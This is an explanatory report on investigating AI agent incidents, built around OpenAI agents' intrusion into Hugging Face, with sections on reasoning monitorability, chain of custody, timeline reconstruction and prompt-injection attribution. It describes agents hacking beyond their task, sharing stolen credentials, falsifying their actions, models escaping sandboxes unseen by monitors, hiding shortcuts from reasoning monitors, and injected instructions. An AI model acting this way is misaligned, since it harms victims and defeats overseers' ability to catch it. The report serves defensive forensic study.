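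A search of the reasoning alone would have suggested that the problem was shrinking. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 is about 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty was responsible. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The percentages come from one small run and may not carry over to other models, but for an investigator the episode means that a model's training history affects how much weight its reasoning deserves.

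Finding nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning is evidence of an honest mistake, but much weaker evidence if the model often leaves its shortcuts unmentioned. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that a knowing shortcut and an honest mistake are equally likely, and that honest mistakes never come with suspicious reasoning. If the model leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned, finding nothing suspicious lowers the probability of a knowing shortcut from 50% to about 10%. If it leaves 36.4% unmentioned, the probability falls only to about 27%.

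Newer models also need to write down less of their reasoning. Drawing on pre-release tests, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take the student about six minutes.

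AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models hide things unprompted. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied the same two abilities. It found that better pretraining improves models' ability to reason without writing the steps down, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase their control over what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

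Relying on the record of actions instead would not solve the problem. In another AISI test, a monitor had access only to models' actions as they tried to escape simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. An investigator has more time than a monitor and can compare more records, but will face the same difficulty when each action looks ordinary. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

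The Hugging Face case is the best argument for keeping agents' reasoning anyway. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, as in this example: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, which makes an innocent misunderstanding much harder to believe. The reasoning was also useful where tool results were unreliable. Agents that set out to falsify their actions showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. METR is unsure why, but suggests that OpenAI's efforts to avoid training on the chain of thought may have contributed. Rein also notes that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in reasoning and logs, and considers current models relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from human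 reviewers.

Earlier work by Google DeepMind found that reasoning is more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task (discussed in METR, 2025). A break-in that takes hundreds of agents several days needs a great deal of planning, much of which will probably appear in writing, while deleting a database takes one call and hardly any thought. The chain of thought may therefore be least informative in short, everyday accidents, and as models get better at working without it, the problem will extend to harder tasks.

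An explicit statement of intent still needs interpretation. An agent may write down a plan and then drop it, so investigators should check whether the next tool call carried it out. The text can also be hard to follow. METR found that short excerpts from the transcripts were difficult to understand without a lot of surrounding context, and marked places in its paraphrases where it was unsure what the agent meant.

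### Chain of custody and the courts

Even a sound record loses value if nobody can show where it came from. Brezinski and Killalea ask investigators to document who found and collected each piece of evidence, when and where they did so, who examined it, how it was stored and how it changed hands. For an agent's transcript, the collector should also save the search query used to select it and immediately hash the exported file. Anyone who receives the file can then recompute the hash to confirm that the file is the same.

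Investigators usually have to transform agent records before they can use them, and they should record each change in the custody record. METR, for example, reconstructed when individual actions happened and reassembled files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of board entries. Another investigator might do either step differently, so the unaltered export has to remain available alongside the working copy.

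METR depended on OpenAI for parts of this chain. It could request data but couldn't extract it directly from OpenAI's systems. It saw no message board activity dated between 26 June and 6 July, and had only OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical to the incident was missing. OpenAI had kept the old package server's storage, so someone may still be able to check that claim. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

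In a US federal court, the party offering a record has to produce enough evidence that it is what they claim. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, one way to do this for a machine's output is to show that the process produces an accurate result. Since December 2017, Rule 902 has also let a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic process generated a record accurately, or that a copy matches the original. People usually check that a copy matches by comparing hashes. The other side can still argue that the record is misleading.

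An agent's apology is hard to classify under these rules because it reads like an admission, but no person made it. The US hearsay rule limits the use of statements that people make outside court, and courts have generally not applied it to output that a machine produces by itself. A court could therefore admit an apology and still give it very little weight. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published for comment a draft Rule 707, which would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert testimony when no expert presents it. The draft rule seems more relevant to an AI model's analysis of a transcript than to a plain log of tool calls.

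After Parliament repealed an earlier statutory test in 1999, English courts presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it had not. Prosecutors used records from the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting system to convict hundreds of people who ran local branches. The defendants had little access to the information about faults that could have cleared them. Somebody harmed by an AI agent could be in a similar position, because the developer and the deployer hold most of the records. Winter (2026) argues more broadly in *Suspicious Minds* that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it.

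OpenAI assured METR that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. That was enough for a voluntary inquiry, but in a contested court case OpenAI would probably need a witness to explain how its systems recorded each step, how its staff selected and exported the transcripts, and why some steps were missing.

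## Reconstructing what the agent did

A reconstruction turns scattered records into a timeline of which agent did what, to which system and with what result. Investigators gather the records, align their timestamps, link each action to an agent, group related actions, and separate actions that had an effect from those that failed. They then look for the decisive step. When one agent has deleted one database, a person can do most of this in an afternoon. The attack on Hugging Face left so many records that both of the main reconstructions relied on AI models to read them.

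Hugging Face, the victim, published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July 2026. It follows the agents' commands closely, but Hugging Face had no access to the agents' reasoning. METR and Redwood Research did have access to it, but relied on Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of what happened on Hugging Face's servers.

### Gathering the sources

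Hugging Face's logs recorded only what reached its systems. While stopping the intrusion, the company retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents were using as a base. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the company's summary of how it matched those logs with records from its own servers. According to the daily counts in noze, 4,914 of the recovered actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems, so production logs alone would probably have missed most of them.

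Much of the material was unreadable at first because the agents had compressed and encrypted it and split it into pieces. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after working out the encoding. Replacing only the credentials found in the plain search would have left most of the exposed ones in use.

METR had a similar sorting job with the message board. OpenAI's copy contained about 20 million files and folders, and 1.2 million of them had names starting with the prefix that agents used for messages. Most of those were fragments, which the investigators pieced together into about 6,000 files. There were also about 63,000 separate messages and about 1,300 transcripts, most of which were many millions of tokens long.

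Some of the evidence was in public shortened links and not in anyone's logs. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes an investigation that began when three people at a startup called Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. They searched public link-scanning tools and found that agents had stored code in chains of shortened links, each holding a fragment of the code and the address of the next link. With colleagues from several research groups, they decoded more than 80,000 payloads (pieces of code or data that the agents had sent) in about two weeks. Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched its own findings, but it had not known about this list of links, which had stayed public for over two months. The list contained access keys, which Hugging Face had already revoked in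 July.

That match supports Hugging Face's reconstruction, because outsiders arrived at the same payloads without its logs. But a payload shows only what an agent tried to run, so the match is weaker evidence of how much damage the agents did.

### Putting events on one clock

Investigators usually convert every time to UTC and use events that appear in two logs to measure how far the clocks disagree. METR's transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the team looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and spread the messages in between evenly. If an agent saw time t_a at message a and time t_b at message b, then message k between them gets the estimate:

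t_k = t_a + (k − a)/(b − a) × (t_b − t_a)

Suppose an agent saw the time 14:00:00 at message 200 and 14:10:00 at message 240. Message 210 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:02:30. But if a download between messages 204 and 205 took eight of those ten minutes, message 210 came at about 14:08:30, and the estimate is about six minutes too early.

To measure such errors, METR hid known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours out. This test understates the errors, because known times tend to cluster, so the hidden one usually had a close neighbour. The 20 exact times from OpenAI were a more independent check. Ten were for actions that already had a time in the transcript, and the two times agreed to within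 seconds. The other ten were for actions in between, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of the exact times.

A timing error of a few minutes is tolerable in an attack that lasted days, but it could make cause and effect appear reversed when two agents were answering each other every few seconds. Investigators can check the sequence using logical order, since an agent cannot read a message before another has written it. They can also use it to catch bad time estimates. METR's analysis placed one case of transcript tampering before the message board existed, and the investigators concluded that this was probably a mistake.

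The length of an incident depends on which events investigators count. The agent actions that Hugging Face recovered run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about four and a half days. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company later corrected its wording to clarify that only about two and a half of those days were inside its infrastructure. The difference affects how many days of logs a customer should check. OpenAI's timeline starts earlier, in May.

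### Which agent acted

When a person lets an agent use their login, the systems it reaches normally record the person's name. Suppose Maria has two agents working for her and is also using the company's database in her browser. The database log shows that "maria" deleted a table at 14:02:07. If both agents sent a command within that second, the timestamp isn't enough to identify which one deleted the table. If one of them had passed Maria's login to a sub-agent, the sub-agent could also have deleted it, and the database log would contain no record that the sub-agent existed.

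Something similar happened at Hugging Face on a much larger scale. On 10 July, according to OpenAI, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board for others to use. Any action taken with one of them would appear in Hugging Face's records under the name of a customer who had nothing to do with it. Agents later shared a stolen production credential in the same way. One run used it through a chain of outside web services, so the network address would not have pointed to OpenAI either.

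Proof that an OpenAI agent had used a leaked credential would not be enough to link that use to this attack, because agents in an unrelated training run had used six other exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. OpenAI has no evidence connecting that run to this attack.

From the victim's side, many agents that share credentials and a base can look like one intruder. Hugging Face's summary of its timeline refers throughout to "the agent", whereas METR counted about 700 agents in the attack. METR could tell them apart because it had each agent's transcript and could trace messages to the step that produced them. Even so, for its first two visits to OpenAI, METR mistook "PHASEONE", usually the name of one of the most important agents, for a stage in a group project. The agents also had trouble identifying one another, and by the end of 13 July, 19 of them had published keys so that others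 could check who had signed a message.

The best remedy is to give every run its own short-lived credential that names both the person and the agent. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard, has a field for the party acting on someone's behalf, which can hold a whole chain of delegation. The field helps only if the receiving system logs it. If a system accepts only a person's login, the scaffold can attach a unique identifier to each request and log it, but this works only if the receiving system logs the identifier too.

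### Grouping actions and checking their effects

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, which would take a person about 294 hours to read at one minute each. The company grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, which cuts the reading to about 105 hours at the same rate per cluster. Its animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, further sorts the activity into nine phases. Grouping makes the overall pattern of an attack easier to see. In this case, 44% of the actions fell on 11 July, the day the agents entered production systems. But grouping can also hide a single important action among dozens of routine ones, so each cluster should link back to the original entries.

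Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, told Forlini that every destructive call the agents made to the cloud provider was a dry run, which simulates an action without performing it. An investigator who assessed the damage by counting commands would have reported much destruction that never happened.

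Counting an agent's failed attempts can be just as misleading, because one success can matter more than all of them. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still got into one object that contained 136 keys.

The same article recommends stating access, modification and publication separately, which is good advice for any incident timeline. For example, the agents gained permission to change Hugging Face's code, but the company found no unauthorised change and confirmed that its published packages matched their expected fingerprints. Each finding rests on a different record. Investigators need the code's own history to tell whether the agents made any of the changes that the permission log shows were possible.

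Claims about why an agent did something need the same care. Hugging Face first said that five customer datasets the agents had opened contained solutions to the test. On 30 July it changed this to say that the datasets' names and files suggested a connection. It was clear that the agents had accessed the datasets, but the company had inferred what the files were.

### AI analysts and their errors

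Hugging Face ran AI agents over its log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried hosted models, but found that the providers' safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked requests full of real attack commands. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

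The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. METR ran into safety filters too, but OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the hacking-related filters. Few companies could arrange that during an incident, so Hugging Face's advice to test a self-hosted model in advance is sensible even for teams that expect to use a hosted one.

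METR gave the more detailed account of how well AI analysts performed. Its team had GPT-5.6 Sol read the full transcripts in 12 sweeps, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. The model listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI analysts then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions. They produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the output from some sweeps.

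All this reading accounts for the bill of roughly $400,000 in model credits. It also made OpenAI's rate limit important. If the average transcript had five million tokens, one sweep of 1,300 transcripts would cover 6.5 billion tokens. Twelve sweeps would take more than 32 hours at the original limit of 40 million tokens a minute, but a little over three hours at the 400 million OpenAI allowed on the last visit.

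The analysts made several kinds of error:

- **Missed data.** One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. In another check, the team could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, while OpenAI's more careful search of the same transcripts found six.
- **Invented findings.** An analyst reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
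- **False alarms.** A sweep for agents that considered warning a human returned ten cases, of which between three and six were real.
- **Charitable summaries.** GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent proposed malicious code under a harmless description, the analyst's summary did not clearly call this malicious or deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first had been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the proposal.

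The charitable summaries are the most worrying of these errors because a spot check may not catch them. Every fact in such a summary can be accurate while the overall impression is wrong, so a person has to read the original passage and decide how to describe what the agent did.

The choice of analyst made this harder because GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for the analysis, had also driven some of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign of deception in its analysis but was not confident it would have noticed any. METR also worried that reading about agents helping each other might make the model more likely to do the same. Hugging Face avoided this problem by using an unrelated model. OpenAI could have run an open-weight model on its own machines, which would have kept the transcripts inside the company. Even a weaker model would have been useful for rechecking a random sample.

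Investigators can also measure how much their analysts miss by planting known events in copies of the transcripts and counting how many the analysts find. Reading a sample of the transcripts that a sweep marked as clean helps too, but a small sample proves little. METR thinks that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of its analysts' errors, but that no human team could have covered the material in the time available.

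### The decisive step

The decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, and *DCFA* (2026) uses much the same definition. Let a failed run be τ = (s_1, …, s_n), and let M be the set of steps that contain a mistake. Let τ_t be the run that results if someone corrects step t and lets the agents carry on, and let F be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The decisive step is then:

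t* = min { t ∈ M : F(τ_t) = 0 }

Without the restriction to mistakes, the first step would nearly always qualify, because an agent could have prevented most accidents by starting with an extra backup. Since models behave differently from run to run, F(τ_t) is a probability, which investigators can estimate only by replaying the run.

In this example, a company asks a group of agents to delete accounts that closed more than two years ago and then invoice the remaining customers.

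| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for a list of accounts that closed more than two years ago |
| 2 | Research agent | Searches by last login instead of closing date, and returns 400 accounts, 150 of them still open |
| 3 | Planner | Checks that the list is not empty and passes it on |
| 4 | Database agent | Deletes all 400 accounts |
| 5 | Storage agent | Deletes the only backup, as its routine requires after a clean-up |
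| 6 | Research agent | Counts the remaining accounts |
| 7 | Invoicing agent | Cannot find 150 customers and reports an error |

The failure becomes visible at step 7, but the invoicing agent did nothing wrong. The database agent did the damage at step 4 by following its instructions. The decisive step is step 2, because a correct search would have left the 150 open accounts alone. A better check at step 3 would also have saved them, but step 2 is earlier.

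*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step differently, as the earliest point after which every feasible continuation fails. Here that is step 5, because staff or agents could have restored the accounts until the backup was gone. Both answers are useful, since step 2 shows which error to correct and step 5 shows where a delay would have given somebody time to notice.

Some failures have no decisive step. If the planner had also sent the database agent a second wrong list with the same 150 accounts, correcting only one list would not have saved the accounts. The Hugging Face attack may be such a failure, because several agents reproduced the same method of entry, and stopping the agent that found it might only have delayed the others.

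### Automated failure attribution

Finding the decisive step by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using models. Zhang and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark in 2025, with 184 failed multi-agent runs, each labelled with the responsible agent and step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the benchmark's three basic strategies. A model can read the whole log at once, judge it one step at a time, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contains the mistake. Even the leading models of the time were poor at finding the exact step.

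Errors compound in the halving strategy. A log of 64 steps needs six choices, so a model that makes each one correctly 80% of the time will reach the right step only about 26% of the time (0.8^6).

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two measures researchers use to score these methods. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the method picks the exact step. Agent accuracy is the share in which the chosen step belongs to the right agent. In the example above, a method that picked step 6 would get the agent right but the step wrong, and would direct the investigator to a harmless count.

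Newer methods give the model more structure. AgentRx has a model write rules that a correct run should satisfy, checks every step against them, and gives the violations to a second model to judge. *DCFA* maps which steps depend on which others. AgenTracer is a small model trained on about 2,500 labelled failures. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores each step for progress towards the goal and picks the one with the lowest score.

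*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces how a mistake spreads from one step to later ones, and reports that this method identified the right step more often than the others it compared on both parts of Who&When. All the methods were markedly less accurate at identifying the step than the agent. Direct screening by a language model, for example, found the right agent in 53% of runs from hand-built systems but the right step in only 19%. On runs from automatically generated systems, the figures were 42% and 29%.

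These scores may overstate how well the methods would do after a real accident. Longer logs make the decisive step harder to find, and researchers have only recently built benchmarks for long logs, such as LongRCA Bench, which *RecordRoute* (2026) cites. The benchmarks also mostly count a run as a failure when its final answer is wrong, but an agent can finish its task correctly and still delete a database along the way. An investigator would have to specify which harm the method should explain.

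For now, the methods are most useful for choosing where to start reading. An investigator can ask for the five most likely steps instead of one, then work backwards from the harmful action and check what information each earlier step passed on. In the example, the investigator would ask where the database agent got its list and reach step 2 after two questions.

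## Telling injection, faulty goals and tool errors apart

Investigators who know which step went wrong still have to find out why, because the same wrong step can have very different causes. Suppose a manager asks an office agent to "send the customer file to our auditors". The agent searches the company's inbox and address book, then emails the details of 8,000 customers to an outside address that the company's current auditors do not use. That email could have at least seven causes.

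| Possible cause | How it leads to the email | What the records should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A message in the inbox tells AI agents to send customer files to the address | The planted text in the context before the agent settled on the address | The agent picks the address just as often without that text |
| Misgeneralised goal | Training rewarded the agent for finishing requests, so it sends the file to any plausible recipient | Similar acts in unrelated runs; reasoning that puts finishing first | The act disappears when one document or tool result changes |
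| Tool error | The address book returns the wrong firm's address | A mismatch between the tool's result and the address book itself | The tool returned the right address |
| Ambiguous instruction | The company has used two audit firms, and "our auditors" could mean either | Nothing in the context that settles which firm | The request or system prompt named the firm |
| Excessive permission | The agent can send any file to anyone without approval | Permission settings and mail logs with no check | A person approved the email |
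| Plain misreading | The right address is in the context, but the agent copies one from an email signature | The right address in the context; reasoning that misstates it | The right address never reached the context |
| Malicious user | The person typing as the manager wants the file to leak | The address in the user's own messages; an odd login | The address first appears in outside material |

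Investigators can shorten this list fastest by finding where the address first appears in the transcript. An address in the manager's own message points to the manager, someone using the manager's account, or a typing mistake. An address in a stranger's email makes injection more likely. If the address comes from an address book result, investigators can check the address book itself. If it appears nowhere before the agent uses it, the model probably made it up.

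The search can mislead, because attackers disguise planted text. In a 2026 case that Willison quotes, the text began by imitating a tool's error message, so someone skimming the log could have taken it for a tool error. Leaks can also happen without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the settings stored on the computer instead and leaked live passwords.

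Excessive permissions rarely explain an incident on their own, because they show how the agent could send the email outside the company but not why it did. A misgeneralised goal is the hardest cause to establish, because doing so requires evidence of how the model behaves across many situations and a single transcript covers only one. An investigator who suspects this cause needs other runs in which the agent had the same opportunity but no planted text, faulty tool or vague request could explain its behaviour.

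### A chain of causes

Ezell and colleagues took their framework for agent incidents from aviation and other industries. Aviation investigators treat a pilot's mistake as the last in a series of causes that may begin with the airline's management. The framework divides the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors, including the agent's training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffold, stay the same wherever the agent works. Contextual factors are specific to a particular job, such as the wording of the task, the tools the agent had and the information it could reach. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues use this term only for flaws that an investigator can observe in the agent's output or behaviour, so it does not imply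 that an agent thinks like a person.

In the auditor example, a misgeneralised goal is a system factor and a misreading is a cognitive error. Planted text, a wrong tool result, a vague request and excessive permission are contextual factors. The taxonomy has no separate entry for a malicious user, so investigators have to add one.

Cognitive errors are the most direct cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors bring them about. A finding that "the agent misread the address" is therefore incomplete, because the scaffold may have cut off a long result or put two addresses side by side. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, had at least three causes: an attacker could put text in the inbox, the model acted on that text, and the scaffold filtered neither the malicious email nor the outgoing data. Removing any one of these causes might have prevented the leak.

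Several system factors can also combine unexpectedly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which thought that several training changes that each seemed beneficial might have combined to cause the problem.

The boundaries between the groups are loose. For example, a reward used in training is part of the system, but it also expresses what the task is. Ezell and colleagues suggest filing such a factor wherever it best helps someone find a fix. That works within one investigation, but it would make totals across many incidents unreliable, because two teams could file the same cause differently.

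The framework also matches each kind of record to the causes it can help identify. User prompts and tool state help identify contextual factors, and change logs help identify system factors. Investigators identify cognitive errors mainly by examining the model's reasoning, responses and actions, and by rerunning it. If a provider withholds the reasoning, its customer will find it especially hard to tell whether the model misread something or followed planted text.

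### Replaying the run with one thing changed

A transcript may establish that planted text reached the agent before it sent the file, but not that the agent would have behaved differently without it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should back the claim with an experiment. The investigator restores the agent to a saved point, changes only the history it sees, and lets it continue. In practice, the work goes like this:

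1. Find the decisive step and restore the context as it stood just before it.
2. List everything that had entered that context, including the request, system prompt, memory, summaries, tool results and retrieved documents.
3. Swap the real tools for stand-ins that return the recorded results, so that no replay sends a real email.
4. Decide what will count as harm and how many replays to run.
5. Replay the unaltered context that many times.
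6. Change one suspect element, leave everything else alone, and run the same number of replays.
7. Compare the two rates of harm, then return to step 6 for the next suspect.

Investigators can easily start from the wrong step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that obeys a planted instruction to issue a refund. The agent makes the decision one step before the call that pays the refund. To find the decision, Shah has the model redo each step in turn and lets the run continue from there.

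Suppose the office agent reads the planted email at step 2, writes a plan that names the outside address at step 3, opens the customer file at step 4 and sends it at step 5. If harm follows in 14 of 20 runs restarted at step 3 but in all 20 restarted at step 4, the agent committed itself at step 3. Restarting at step 1 may also change the outcome, but perhaps only because the model then redoes step 3. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which restarting clearly changes the outcome. Shah checked the method on small artificial models with known answers, which is weaker evidence than a test on real accidents.

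The right alteration depends on the suspected cause. For injection, the investigator replaces the planted passage with harmless text of the same length, because deleting it would also shorten the context. For a tool error, they put the correct address into the tool's result, and for an ambiguous request, they name the audit firm. For a misgeneralised goal, they instead keep the opportunity for harm but change the company, the file and the wording, then check whether the harm persists.

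Pakhomov and Nijkamp also suggest keeping a passage word for word and changing only who it appears to come from. In one experiment they cite, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was presented as a message from a user, tool or memory instead of as part of the model's own reasoning. Investigators could use the same change to test whether the office agent obeyed the planted text because it attributed the text to the manager.

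An altered history still has to be consistent with the rest of the agent's environment. If an investigator removes a mistaken deletion from the history but leaves the database damaged, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen, and its behaviour there is weak evidence about the accident.

### How many replays are enough

Suppose the agent sends the file in 14 of 20 replays with the planted text, and in 1 of 20 with harmless text in its place. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the text made no difference. There were 15 harmful runs among the 40, so the test works out how often at least 14 of them would fall in the first group by luck:

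p = [C(20,14) × C(20,1) + C(20,15) × C(20,0)] / C(40,15) ≈ 0.00002

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The probability is about 1 in 50,000, so luck is not a plausible explanation. If the planted text never prevents harm, about 93% of the harmful runs that included it would have been harmless without it (0.65 divided by 0.70).

Suppose instead that harm occurs in 3 of 20 replays with the text and 1 of 20 without it. The same test gives a probability of about 0.30, so the text might triple the risk or have no effect. The true rate of harm could plausibly be from 5% to 36% with the text, and from 1% to 24% without it. If the true rates were 15% and 5%, investigators would need around 130 replays of each version to have an 80% chance of getting a probability below the usual threshold of 0.05.

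Investigators should also fix the number of replays in advance, because someone who keeps going until the result looks convincing will eventually blame a harmless passage. Testing many passages creates a similar risk. With 20 harmless passages and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of wrongly blaming at least one could be as high as 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Dividing the threshold by the number of passages tested, to 0.0025 here, limits that chance to 5%, and the result of 14 against 1 still easily meets the stricter threshold.

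*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed runs, applies a looser standard. It defines a step as responsible if at least one of several corrected versions makes the run succeed when the agent redoes everything after it. But if each rerun has a 10% chance of succeeding anyway, at least one of five will succeed 41% of the time, even when the step didn't cause the failure. The definition is useful for finding a repair that might work, but it is too loose for assigning blame.

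Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims. A report that relies on replays should give the number of runs and both rates of harm, so readers can tell a result of 14 against 1 from one of 3 against 1.

### When removing either cause works

Suppose the file leaves the company in 70% of runs when the planted text is present and the agent can send email without approval, but never when either condition is missing. An investigator who removes one condition at a time would attribute the full 70 percentage points to each, or 140 in total.

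Shah divides the credit using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages how much each cause adds over every possible order of the causes. The planted text adds nothing if it comes first and 70 points if it comes second, so it gets the average, 35. The missing approval check also gets 35. In a test with two joint causes and one irrelevant step, Shah's program scored the causes 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant step about zero.

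A company does not need this division to choose a repair, since removing either cause would have prevented the leak. It should add the approval check, which would also catch the next planted text.

If two emails contain the same planted instruction, removing only one does not change the agent's behavior. Investigators should therefore test related inputs together before ruling any of them out.

### Tracing an action to a passage

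A long context might contain 200 passages, and 20 replays for each would take 4,000 runs. Researchers have developed faster ways to shortlist passages. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) divides the context into groups of passages and scores each group by how much it contributes to the model's output. It keeps the highest-scoring groups and splits them again until single passages remain.

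*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights, which are numbers inside a model that reflect how strongly it draws on each earlier word as it writes. The method averages only the highest weights in each passage, and repeats the calculation on random parts of the context because several copies of a planted instruction would otherwise split the attention.

In one test, Wang, Geng and colleagues used documents averaging about 11,000 words, each with the same malicious instruction planted five times. Each method had to name five 100-word passages. Precision is the share of named passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of contaminated passages that the method named.

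| Method | Precision | Recall | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its source | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 seconds |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 seconds |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 seconds |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 seconds |

Removing one passage at a time worked poorly because other copies of the instruction remained. Asking the model to identify the source was little better. Wang, Zou and colleagues warn that planted text can also direct a model to cite the wrong source.

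*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does not need the model that acted. It splits a document into segments, uses a trained detector to find those with planted instructions, and then looks for nearby text that does not fit the rest of the document. On simulated agent tasks, the overlap between the text it marked and the planted text ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

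PromptLocate is used only after someone has established that a document contains an injection, and it can do badly on long contexts. When Wang, Geng and colleagues ran it on their long documents, about 1,093 of the 1,173 tokens it marked as injected were clean. They suspect the detector was not trained on long texts.

Attention weights are unavailable for most commercial models, so investigators have to use an open model as a stand-in. In a test with three planted instructions, AttnTrace used a much smaller model to find 92% of the contaminated passages behind GPT-5's answers. However, the planted instructions were explicit, and a stand-in may be less reliable when the real model reacted to something subtle.

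Splitting an instruction into four pieces also made AttnTrace less accurate. When it flagged five passages, its recall on three sets of documents was between 0.77 and 0.87. Flagging ten raised recall to between 0.88 and 0.98, but more than half of the flagged passages contained no part of the instruction.

More fundamentally, a method set to return five passages will return five even if nobody planted anything, as it would after an incident caused by a misgeneralised goal. Wang, Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a model's output also depends on the model itself, which their method does not trace. The list is therefore only a guide to which passages investigators should replay first.

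### Influence without permission

Even a correct trace can lead to a benign passage. If the manager does not supply the auditors' address, the agent has to look it up, and the address book result will strongly influence the email, as it should.

*CausalArmor* (2026) compares the user's influence on an action with that of untrusted text by removing one passage at a time. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested a reconstruction of this method on 24 matched cases. Each case kept the authorised action the same and changed only whether a necessary detail, such as the account number for a bank transfer, came from the user or from a legitimate tool. Moving the detail from the user to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, this harmless change shifted the method's score more than switching to an action the user had not authorised.

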